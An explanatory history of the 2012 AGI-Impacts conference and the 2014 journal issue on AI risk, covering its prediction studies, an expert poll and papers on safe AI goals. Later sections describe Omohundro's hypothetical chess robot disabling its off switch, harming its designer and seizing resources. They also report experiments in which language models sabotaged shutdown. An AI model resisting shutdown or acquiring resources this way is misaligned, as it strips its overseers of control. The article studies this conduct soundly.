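# AGI-Impacts 2012 and the Journal Issue on the Risks of General AI

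## The Oxford meeting of December 2012

AGI-Impacts was a conference on the effects and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research group directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, organised it at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. FHI billed it as the first conference on the subject. AGI-12, the fifth annual conference of researchers trying to build AGI, ran at the same site from 8 to 11 December. FHI hosted both under the name Winter Intelligence. Nine of the contributions to AGI-Impacts appeared in 2014 as a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller.

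### Builders and risk researchers

The people who met at AGI-12 saw their work as a return to AI's original goal. The field had set out to build thinking machines, found the task very hard, and turned for some decades to "narrow AI", systems that each do one tightly limited job. According to the announcement *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* (2012) on PhilEvents, a calendar of philosophy events, more and more researchers thought the return necessary and feasible. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial to the special issue, Müller (2014) attributed a stronger view to the AGI-12 participants, that existing approaches were in principle sufficient to reach human-level intelligence in the foreseeable future. Ben Goertzel, chairman of the AGI company Novamente, had founded the conference series and chaired AGI-12.

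The risk researchers worried that the builders' success could lead to superintelligence, an intelligence far above the human level in nearly all respects, which might pose an existential risk (a risk to the survival of humanity). On the eve of the meeting, FHI finished a series of posts on the five largest such risks, leaving AI for last as the most fearsome. *Mini advent calendar of Xrisks* (2012) rates current understanding of the danger as "very low" and gives total human extinction as the likely result.

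FHI's closest ally was the Singularity Institute, a Californian group founded in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the group had spent twelve years largely building a movement, and that from 2013 it planned to spend a much larger share of the money it raised on research.

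The two communities were divided over an argument with several steps. *Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) quotes a version that Goertzel had set out in order to criticise it. In this version, a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might still drift into something with little respect for them. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which the system repeatedly improves itself and people have little hope of stopping it. A hard takeoff that starts from a design that is not provably friendly would very probably produce a system that does not respect the right of humans to exist.

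One could take the risk seriously without sharing the builders' optimism about how soon general AI would arrive. Müller argued that when extinction is at stake, even a 3% chance is enough to motivate research, just as a 3% chance of a crash would make a passenger get off a plane. This seems right as a reason to do research, but research is inexpensive, and the comparison does not tell a builder what to do differently.

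The heads of the two communities, Muehlhauser and Goertzel, were already talking in public. In January 2012 Muehlhauser began a written exchange, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He opened it by listing what he thought they agreed on, including that humans were "on a risky course in general".

### The call for papers, the organisers and the money

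The call went to the AGI builders' own mailing list, among other places. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) asked how best to predict the impact of intelligent and superintelligent machines, and how computer science, mathematics and philosophy might combine to estimate it. It also asked which research directions to explore and which to avoid, and how to maintain rigour in a field that cannot run experiments. Its last and most practical questions were which methods are best for making advanced AI safe and predictable, and whether one could found a rigorous study of control methods that would lead to security protocols people could implement.

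Authors had until 31 August 2012 to send an abstract of 400 to 800 words, and FHI promised decisions by the end of September. The call also advertised the "2012 Turing Prize for Best AGI Safety Paper", a $1,000 award from the Singularity Institute for exceptional research on safe architectures or goals for AGI. Contributions to either conference were eligible. FHI's call restricted the prize to presenters, while the university's event page, the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), opened it to anyone attending. The winner was a presenter, so the difference had no effect.

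According to Müller, he and Bostrom ran the academic side, with support from FHI research fellows Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side, with help from Alexandre Erler, Daniel Dewey, Armstrong and others. The organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions (28%) after double-blind review. Armstrong, Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh were among the successful authors. AGI-12 accepted a larger share, 34 of 80 submissions (42.5%), according to Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012) in its proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*. The two rates are not quite comparable, since the AGI-Impacts call asked only for abstracts and the reviewers presumably judged those.

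The two lists of sponsors have no name in common. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* (2012), the advance announcement, lists AISB (the British society for AI research) and "AGI". After the event, Müller thanked the European Network for Cognitive Systems, Interaction and Robotics and an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens. His list is probably the better guide to who paid, as bodies may have been named on the announcement without giving money. AGI-12 had its own backers, including FHI, Goertzel's company Novamente and Kurzweil AI.

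### The programme

AGI-12, the conference for AGI builders, opened on Saturday 8 December with a day of keynotes. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden spoke on creativity, and the roboticist Angelo Cangelosi on how robots might get from sensing and moving to using symbols. Between their talks, David Hanson, who makes lifelike humanoid robots, spoke that morning about making AGI benevolent, which he hoped to do by building it. The proceedings, which went to press in October, give his subject as "Humanoid Robotics and AGI", but the final schedule lists his talk as "Open source genius machines who care", with a subtitle about growing friendly AGI through "Lovable Characters".

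Bostrom followed after lunch with "The Superintelligence Control Problem". *The SuperIntelligence Control Problem* (2013), a short notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes a talk about machines that can improve themselves, the catastrophic risks they might bring, and what one can predict once such a system is free to act in the outside world. Bach and colleagues add that it dealt with the dynamics of AGI goal systems. Bostrom made a fuller case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Goertzel later summarised it, human-level AGI would very probably lead to superintelligence fairly soon, and superintelligence would very probably end terribly unless its makers had met some extremely specific conditions. If so, even a 1% chance that human-level AGI is near would deserve careful attention. Bostrom gave the talk as a keynote at AGI-12, not at AGI-Impacts, and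 nothing else was scheduled at that hour, so an AGI builder who skipped the risk conference could still have heard its central worry from its best-known advocate.

On Sunday, speakers presented contributed papers in fifteen-minute talks, with a long panel discussion after each group. Most papers concerned cognitive architectures (designs that join perception, memory and reasoning in one system) or mathematical models of ideal agents. A session on "Conceptual and Contextual Issues" included two papers on AI safety by Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. One of them, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", won the Turing Prize, which the Singularity Institute awarded at the event for the best safety paper, although it was presented at the conference on building general AI rather than at AGI-Impacts. The institute had named the prize after Alan Turing because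 he foresaw both thinking machines and the loss of control over them; he had written that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

AGI-Impacts overlapped with AGI-12, although the published call had placed it "immediately following" that conference. On the morning of Monday 10 December, AGI-12 held two tutorials, one by the philosopher Aaron Sloman and one on a cognitive architecture called CHREST. The first AGI-Impacts session began at 1:45 pm. On Tuesday, AGI-12 had a session on neuroscience and then a discussion, led by Goertzel and Joscha Bach, of whether the various approaches to AGI could share one road map. The second AGI-Impacts session started at 1:30 pm.

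AGI-Impacts had two keynotes of its own. Bruce Schneier, an expert on computer security and cryptography, drew on his new book *Liars and Outliers*. In Müller's summary, Schneier's thesis is that security has to mature into a wider discipline that depends on establishing and maintaining trust, which many parties undermine, including agents of the state. The thesis is about human societies, and it bears on AGI mainly by suggesting that keeping a machine safe depends on the conduct of the people and governments around it as well as on technical locks. Schneier contributed no article to the special issue, so his keynote was followed up less than the other, which Steve Omohundro, founder of the firm Self-Aware Systems, gave. In his posted abstract, *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2012), he used a chess robot to argue that simple goals can make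 autonomous systems dangerous.

Ten of the eleven accepted talks can be identified with fair confidence. Müller states that the nine articles in the special issue came from the eleven papers and two keynotes. One article is by Omohundro, a keynote speaker, so the other eight must be accepted papers. In *Volunteers for AGI12?*, a message looking for helpers, Sandberg (2012) named two more people as presenting papers: Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and the economist Robin Hanson. The message was sent three weeks before the meeting, so it does not prove that either of them spoke, but Hanson did. He updated his blog post *Em Econ, London Style* (Hanson, 2012) with links to the slides and audio of his AGI-Impacts talk, and added the video in May 2013.

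Readers need three terms to follow the list of talks. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent tries to bring about the outcome with the highest number it can. Machine ethics is the project of building moral principles or moral reasoning into machines. Whole brain emulation is the simulation of a particular brain on a computer, in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

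| Authors | Subject | Evidence for the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Predictions about AI | Article, video |
| Ted Goertzel | The path from narrow to general AI | Article |
| Miles Brundage | Limits of machine ethics | Article, video |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Protecting utility functions from shortcuts | Article |
| Ben Goertzel | A design meant to keep its goals as it improves itself | Article |
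| Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov | Machines that learn values from others | Article |
| András Kornai | Moral limits that follow from rationality | Article, notice from his institute |
| Anders Sandberg | Ethics of brain emulation | Article, video |
| Carl Shulman | Using untrustworthy emulations to make trustworthy ones | Abstract, video |
| Robin Hanson | Probably the economics of brain emulation | His own slides, audio and video |

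The eleventh talk does not appear in the special issue, the first videos or Sandberg's message. The order of speakers is also mostly lost, though a bibliographic listing dates Shulman's talk to 11 December. FHI first released recordings of five talks, those by Armstrong, Brundage, Omohundro, Sandberg and Shulman. A reader who asked about the others was told, in a reply posted under *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* (2013), that FHI would probably release only a selection of the best-quality recordings.

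### How far the two groups mixed

Müller thanked the AGI community for its openness to questions of security. He cited its proposal to link the two conferences and the fact that "the vast majority" of the roughly 150 participants in the main AGI meeting also came to AGI-Impacts. The proposal is some evidence of openness, because the community gave up some of the attention at its own meeting to people who thought its project might end in disaster.

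The attendance figure is weaker evidence. It is an organiser's estimate, published more than a year later, and the 150 people were at AGI-12; there is no separate count for AGI-Impacts. It was also very easy for them to attend AGI-Impacts. In June, Furlan (2012) posted the AGI-12 call for papers, *CFP*, which offered AGI-12 participants free admission to AGI-Impacts. By the Monday afternoon they were already there, and no other session was competing for their attendance. A large audience under those conditions shows that the builders did not boycott the subject, but it is hard to conclude much more from it.

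The committees and programmes are better evidence, because names can be checked. For a first meeting, they show a real but small overlap between the builders and the risk researchers. AGI-12's local organising committee consisted of six Oxford people: Sandberg, Bostrom, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Armstrong, Ord and Müller. Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute sat on its programme committee. In July Armstrong (2012), in *AGI-12 conference in Oxford in December*, invited readers of LessWrong, a community blog close to the risk researchers, to submit papers to the builders' conference. Daniel Dewey of FHI had a paper on the mathematics of decisions at AGI-12. Among the builders, Ben Goertzel had work in both programmes, as did Potapov and Rodionov, who worked together. Two of the ten known AGI-Impacts talks were therefore by active builders, and three had authors from FHI or the Singularity Institute.

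The AGI builders and FHI seem to have understood the joint event differently. In their preface to the AGI-12 proceedings, Bach and colleagues wrote that AGI-Impacts would address what AGI will do to the world, how people should act in consequence, and which research they should "most enthusiastically" explore or avoid. FHI's call does not use the word "enthusiastically", and it includes questions about safety methods and control protocols that the preface omits. A preface is limited evidence, but the builders seem to have advertised a discussion of the future, whereas FHI had asked for the beginnings of a safety discipline.

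Attendance also cannot show whether anyone changed their mind, and only a few individuals left accounts. Hibbard is the clearest case of contact with a lasting result. According to MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page*, he became a research associate of the institute during AGI-12. But he was already working on the problem when he came to Oxford. According to the same notice, his two papers drew partly on an earlier public dialogue with Muehlhauser and built on one of the institute's publications. He gained an affiliation and a prize at the meeting, but there is no sign that it changed his views.

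Goertzel's account is more informative, since he did the most to bring the AGI builders to Oxford. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) recalled talking with Bostrom in person "when we co-organized the AGI-Impacts conference". (FHI's announcements do not list him as an organiser, but he advertised both events to the AGI mailing list.) He agreed with Bostrom on a good deal. He expected human-level AGI in one to two decades, sooner than most experts did, and like Bostrom he thought that getting from there to something vastly superhuman would take years rather than decades.

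He did not accept the conclusion. The arguments for existential risk had "some logical foundation", he wrote, but their advocates exaggerated them in two ways. In his view, they treated arguments that a terrible outcome is possible as if they showed it was likely, and they attributed the dangers of one kind of design, a system that maximises a reward, to AI in general. Three years after the meeting, the builder closest to it could state the risk researchers' case accurately but still rejected its strongest form.

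Özkural was harsher. He had a paper in AGI-12 on what it might be like to be a brain simulation, although nothing shows that he attended AGI-Impacts. Fourteen months later he dismissed the risk argument as "AI eschatology". He argued that a conclusion drawn from a long chain of weak causes and strong assumptions is usually very improbable. He also argued that an AI need not be an agent, since a machine that only answers questions has no goals beyond giving the right answer. In his view, a hard takeoff will not happen because experiments and manufacturing take time, and no single laboratory or nation could bring one about.

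The point about chains is fair, and it applies to any argument with four uncertain steps. But it gives a low probability only if the steps are themselves improbable, and Özkural offers no more evidence for his low probabilities than he finds for his opponents' high ones. The question-answering machine shows that a safer design may exist, but not that people will stop there. Oddly, Özkural rejects the risk researchers' forecast but takes up a fair part of their research question. He accepts, with Omohundro, that programmers could give a machine foolish motivations that turn out to be harmful. He then examines benevolent-looking goals, such as maximising intelligence or preserving life, and concludes that some may pose significant risk.

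The joint arrangement did not continue the following year. The AGI conference was held in Beijing in the summer of 2013, and FHI was busy with new projects and planned no Winter Intelligence conference for that winter.

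## The 2014 journal issue and its papers on predicting AI

Nine of the thirteen papers and keynotes from AGI-Impacts were published. Müller explains in his editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, that these nine arrived in time and passed his further review, which included a check with plagiarism software. The submissions were more about risks than about impacts in general, so he dropped "impacts" from the title. Robin Hanson's talk, probably on economics, would have been the clearest exception, but it did not become an article.

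The Singularity Institute told supporters in its December 2012 newsletter to expect the volume in 2013. The first articles went online on 8 April 2014 and the editorial on 24 June. Müller gives no reason for the delay.

### Readers and the book version

Omohundro's article received about 82% of the views for the nine articles in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*. The journal's contents page, which lists views up to 9 June 2015, shows 17,559 for his article and 2,020 for Sandberg's on the ethics of brain emulation. Five of the nine had fewer than 200 each, and Ben Goertzel's had the fewest, 52. These figures cover only the journal's own site, so they exclude people who read copies that authors had posted elsewhere.

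The publishers then suggested a book. In *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) reported about 20,000 downloads in the first year and took them as a sign of significant interest in the volume, but they mostly reflected interest in Omohundro's paper.

The book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), contains all nine articles and two new chapters. In one, Daniel Dewey of FHI wrote about long-term strategies for ending the risk from a fast takeoff to superintelligence. In the other, Mark Bishop argued that machines will lack consciousness, understanding and insight, so there is no good reason to fear an existential risk from AI, and that people should worry about military uses instead.

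### Müller's editorial

Müller compared the risk to a plane with a 3% chance of crashing, and added that studying the risk becomes more urgent if the AGI builders might succeed within decades.

Müller disliked the word "singularity", a popular name for the moment when runaway technical progress transforms the world. Only one submission had it in the title or subtitle, and none of the nine articles used it for the author's own view of the future. He thought the word was "pretty much discredited" among academics, apart from a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers and the debate that followed. He associated it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and complained that Kurzweil's forecasts equate intelligence with computing power.

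Müller ended by doubting whether rigorous work on the subject was possible. Proposals to make a superintelligence friendly, to confine it, or to trust it to be good all assume that it will be an agent with goals, and it might have none. He also wondered whether anything could have goals, as opposed to a technical utility function, without feeling pleasure and pain. If not, people would have moral duties towards a superintelligence with goals. The AI of 2014 was too unspecific to narrow the possibilities, and people might never understand a system far cleverer than themselves, however much they learned about it. He feared that the field's efforts could "look more like theological speculation than like science", but he went ahead because cautious progress was "better than nothing".

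Two years later Müller repeated most of this, much of it word for word, but changed the ending. He now also feared "ideological fervour", and preferred cautious progress to "rushing headlong into the dark". In those two years, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out, Stephen Hawking and others had published warnings, and the press had taken up the story. Müller also saw a divide opening between people who work on the ordinary ethics of AI and people who work on existential risk. He criticised those working on existential risk for ignoring cognitive science (Bostrom had dealt with consciousness in a footnote), and thought either side could be wrong.

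His doubt rested partly on the state of AI at the time, and that part has weakened because researchers can now experiment on capable systems instead of reasoning about every possible one. The worry about systems far cleverer than people is harder to test and still stands.

### A method for judging predictions

The longest article in the issue tried to bring some rigour to one part of the subject. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, counted as a prediction any statement about future AI that events could prove false, and sorted predictions into four types:

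- Timelines and outcomes put dates on milestones, as when Turing estimated how well machines would do in his test by 2000.
- Scenarios are conditional. If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, for example, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans are claims that a course of action will reach its goal, for instance that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI.
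- Issues and metastatements concern problems with some or all approaches to AI, or the field as a whole.

They also listed six methods people use to make predictions, though most real predictions mix several. With a causal model, people predict a result from the forces that produce it, while with a non-causal model they extend a trend without explaining it. Someone taking the outside view expects a case to turn out like similar cases. The other methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

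Expert judgement matters most, because almost every prediction about AI relies on it somewhere. Drawing on the psychology of expertise, Armstrong and colleagues argued that experts' performance depends on the task. Experts do well on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. People predicting when human-level AI will arrive have almost none of these advantages. The reliability of a prediction also depends on whether the goal needs "grind" (hard work and resources) or "insight" (new ideas). Project managers can often estimate grind quite well, but nobody has a good way to predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and colleagues gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that was then unsolved.

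Their most original tool is the counterfactual resiliency check, meant for models that extend a pattern without explaining its causes. The user imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the model would still have held. If not, either the model is wrong, the ordinary understanding of history is wrong, or the model contains a hidden assumption.

Armstrong and colleagues applied the check to a model by Robin Hanson. Hanson treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, agriculture and industry as a series of revolutions, and uses their timing to predict the date and speed of the next one, which he expects AI or brain emulation to bring. But climate or geography could have confined early humans to a few places and shifted the dates of hunting and farming. The ancient Greeks might have begun a slower industrial revolution, or the revolution might have come later if Europe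 had lacked large coal reserves. Chance facts about modern society could also make AI easier or harder to reach. Hanson's pattern therefore seems either to depend heavily on accidents or to conflict with what historians believe.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, did much better. It is hard to think of a small change that would have broken the trend, as long as technological civilisation survives. One candidate is the absence of a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. If that is right, the check has revealed a hidden assumption that a free market exists.

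The comparison is not quite fair to Hanson. For Moore's law, the authors held modern civilisation fixed and looked at about fifty years, but for Hanson they let almost everything vary across all of human history. A pattern can also be useful for prediction even if its dates could have been different. The authors called the method new and in need of refinement, and they used it to find the points on which people disagree, which it seems to do well, rather than to rule models out.

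### Five famous predictions

In 1955 four scientists proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues judged the proposal wildly inaccurate, but still the most reliable estimate available given the evidence at the time, because its writers were the best experts and had broken the problem into parts. Their main mistake was to assume they could capture all of a concept in a formal model because they understood it informally and could capture some of it.

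The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 paper, "Alchemy and AI". He had no background in AI, and readers at the time would have had good reason to discount him. But he was right about a great deal, including the trouble computers would have with ambiguity and context, and the cycle in which early success leads to grand claims and then disappointment. He overreached when he suggested that computers might be near their limit and that intelligence would need non-digital machines. By 2014, chess programs and machine translation had already made these suggestions doubtful.

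The philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. He would seem to people outside to understand the language, but he would not, and he concluded that a computer running a program does not understand anything either. The argument sets no limit on what machines can do, so the authors took their predictions from the intuitions around it. They predicted that AI built on hand-written symbols would fail, and that philosophical work on the gap between symbols and meaning might help designers. They counted both predictions as correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic AI, though that move is good evidence only for the first. They also inferred that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one using ordinary programming, but thought it was too early to judge. The systems behind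 the progress up to 2026 run as software on digital chips, which so far counts against that inference.

**Kurzweil.** For this case the authors ran a test. They split the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and gave them, in random order, to nine volunteers, who were to count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments:

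| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The authors found a success rate of 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. But they had no baseline, such as the score of another well-informed forecaster from 1999, so the rate is hard to judge. One volunteer assessed all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the data, but averaging by volunteer changed the results by only about one percentage point. In reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned himself, he scored 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147. The authors concluded from this that people should trust his model of exponential growth in computing more than his own judgement.

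In an earlier paper, Omohundro had argued that AI systems of almost any design would develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues thought it nearly certain that such drives *could* emerge, but that further assumptions were needed to claim that they very probably *would*. Humans are intelligent agents, yet many do not seek power or self-improvement. An agent without a utility function can in theory lose out to others repeatedly, but in practice the losses may be small, and the agent might reasonably fear that adopting one would mean losing some of its values. They still thought the argument useful as a simplified model of an AI, much as supply and demand curves are of people.

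As further evidence of the danger, they noted that critics kept proposing easy solutions and that the people warning of the danger always found flaws in them. This is weak support, since those people were judging their opponents' proposals.

In his editorial Müller summed up the tests of these five predictions "with the result that they are poor, especially the optimistic ones". This summary is harsher than the article. It fairly describes the Dartmouth proposal and timelines in general, but Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus "very prescient", thought Kurzweil surprisingly good and largely accepted the weaker form of Omohundro's claim. They criticised all of them for overconfidence.

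### The dataset error

The article took its statistics on timelines from Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. They reported that the dates were widely scattered and that more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found no sign of the Maes-Garreau law, the supposed tendency of people to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

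The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had one for whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument, and the study had apparently treated this as a list of experts. As a result, Kurzweil and four others appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Ben Goertzel was counted as a non-expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed that his coding of the data had been misunderstood. The 2014 article repeats the faulty finding.

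The other results do not depend on that column. The scatter stands, and so does the negative result on the Maes-Garreau law. The clustering survives in a weaker form. Armstrong redid the analysis with four groups, and Grace published his figures:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
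| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, as Armstrong warned, but the groups do seem to differ, and the AGI researchers seem the most optimistic. The case studies use none of these statistics. The Singularity Institute's successor therefore overstated the problem when it described the study's findings in general as based on a dataset error, in a note it later added to the 2012 newsletter.

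### Ted Goertzel's forecast

The issue also contained a new forecast, *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, by the sociologist Ted Goertzel, Ben's father. He compared six applied areas: heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer trading, self-driving cars, surveillance and medicine. He concluded that the next stage would require merging narrow AI with "strong AI", by which he meant work on more general intelligence, because programmers wanted to move from single-purpose tools to agents that act independently in complex surroundings, and narrow methods would not be enough. He thought the time was right because computing power and data had grown exponentially for 25 years and people understood the logic of intelligence better. Müller gives Goertzel's time frame as at least a decade and more likely 25 years.

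He was right about the direction, since general-purpose models became the basis of progress and developers have turned them into agents. He was also right to point to computing power and data. But much of the generality came from training large models on more data rather than from merging two research traditions, and a theory of intelligence helped less than he expected. Six cases are a small basis for a forecast about a whole field, and Müller's phrase for the forecast, "increasingly dependent", is so vague that it would have been hard to prove wrong.

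### The expert poll and the record to 2026

Müller's editorial cited a poll to show that the risk was worth studying now. The experts polled put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 above 50%. Müller described this as AI that surpasses people in nearly all respects, but the poll used a less demanding definition, given in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), of a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

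The Oxford participants were one of the poll's four groups. Müller and Bostrom announced the poll at the meeting and sent it about ten days later to 111 people, only seven of whom had come for AGI-Impacts alone. (Müller's editorial gives about 150 participants for AGI-12, and neither text explains the difference.) Of the 111, 72 replied (65%), the highest response rate of any group.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
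|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford participants | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians. The Oxford group supplied 42% of all replies, so it strongly influenced the combined date of 2040, which is eight to ten years earlier than the date for any group other than Oxford's. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a widely available summary, does not show this difference because it lists the combined medians as those of the most-cited authors.

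The Oxford participants also gave the highest average probability of an existential catastrophe in the long run, 24%, against 8% from the most-cited authors. These answers are better evidence of the builders' views than their attendance at AGI-Impacts is, but the group included risk researchers, and everyone in it knew who was asking. Dreyfus declined to take part, calling the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to offer well-founded predictions.

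It is too early to score the poll fully. The 10% date has passed, but one outcome cannot show whether a 10% estimate was right, and the 50% date is fourteen years away. The best evidence on which way forecasters tend to err comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

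The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, so the forecast appears to have been about 28 years too late. Armstrong and colleagues had warned that nobody can predict when an insight will come.

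Todd's explanation of his errors gives some support to their preference for models over judgement. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when extending the faster trend would have been more accurate. But a forecaster in early 2025 still had to judge which trend would last, because the model could not determine that.

If the recent errors are any guide, the Oxford group's estimate of 2040 looks better than the later dates from the other three groups, and may still be too late. But this doesn't prove that machines will be able to do most jobs by 2040. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, and only 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted by the end of 2025.

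## Papers on giving an AI safe goals

Steve Omohundro's *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013) set out the problem behind most of the technical papers, that a system with a harmless-looking goal may do great harm in pursuing it. Omohundro argued that military and economic pressure leads designers to build systems that act approximately rationally. A rational system chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Such systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, replicate and become more efficient, whatever their goals are. Nobody has to program these "drives" in, because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist and has more resources.

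### The chess robot

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. Being unplugged scores badly because an unplugged robot wins no games. To illustrate with numbers that are not his, suppose the robot expects to win 5,000 more games if it stays on, and there is a 50% chance that someone will unplug it tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect 2,500 wins. If it instead spends a day disabling the switch, it will lose five wins but cut the chance to 1%, so it can expect 99% of 4,995 wins, or about 4,945.

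Disabling the switch scores almost twice as high, even though the robot has no fear of death and its designer never mentioned survival. The result is much the same if the robot has to kill the roboticist to stay on, because the utility function doesn't penalize murder. A penalty of 10,000 for resisting would reverse the result, but the designer would have to anticipate the need for it.

The other drives follow in the same way. Money for chess books and tutors would help the robot win, so it has a reason to rob banks. Copies of itself would serve as backups if it were damaged, and a better search algorithm takes effort once but helps it for the rest of its life. The robot would also resist a change that made it play checkers, since it would then play less chess. Omohundro allowed that a system might accept new goals if the alternative was being shut down. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*,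 Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggested a wider exception, in which an AGI changes its utility function to become better at bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail.

The robot makes the calculation only if it considers disabling the switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes this objection using the example of an ordinary chess program, which searches through moves on a board and so will never come across a plan to rob a bank. The objection is right about chess programs, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2018 because developers now build general-purpose agents that can run commands and use the internet.

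Armstrong and colleagues took the drives as a warning of what could happen, not as a law. They pointed out that knowing an agent is a utility maximiser isn't enough to predict what it will do, because any series of decisions fits some utility function, however strange. To predict ruthless behaviour, one must also assume something like a utility function much simpler than human morality. They thought the pressure to become fully rational would be strongest in a competitive environment, where others exploit every weakness. Omohundro started from the same kind of environment, so they disagree less than it first appears.

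Experiments on shutdown support the weaker claim. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a simple task on a computer that was about to shut down. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task, even when told not to interfere, and in some cases did so up to 97% of the time. The rate depended on the wording of the prompt, including how clearly it told the model to allow the shutdown. This behavior fits Omohundro's argument that a system will protect itself in order to finish its task. But a tendency that varies so much with wording is not a universal drive, and some of the resistance may reflect confusion about which instruction took priority.

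### The scaffolding strategy

Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, proposed starting with limited systems that people can prove safe by formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about what a program can do. Those systems, and each generation after them, would help to model human values and forms of government, and to construct safety proofs for more powerful and less limited successors. The strategy takes its name from the building of stone arches, which are unstable until finished. Ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed the form afterwards.

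The plan also requires a way to detect harmful systems early, since someone else might build one in the meantime. Omohundro accepted that this suggests "pervasive surveillance". He hoped that intelligent systems could limit the surveillance to precisely defined dangerous behaviour and provably keep everything else private.

A safety proof is only as reliable as the definition of safety and the description of the world it uses. Ben Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, noted that proving an AGI safe for humans would be very hard because nobody has a complete and consistent formal theory of the physical universe. The early steps avoid most of this difficulty, since a designer might well prove that a program never uses more than a fixed amount of memory, but the later steps need proofs about something more like respect for human values.

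### Hibbard's two-stage agent

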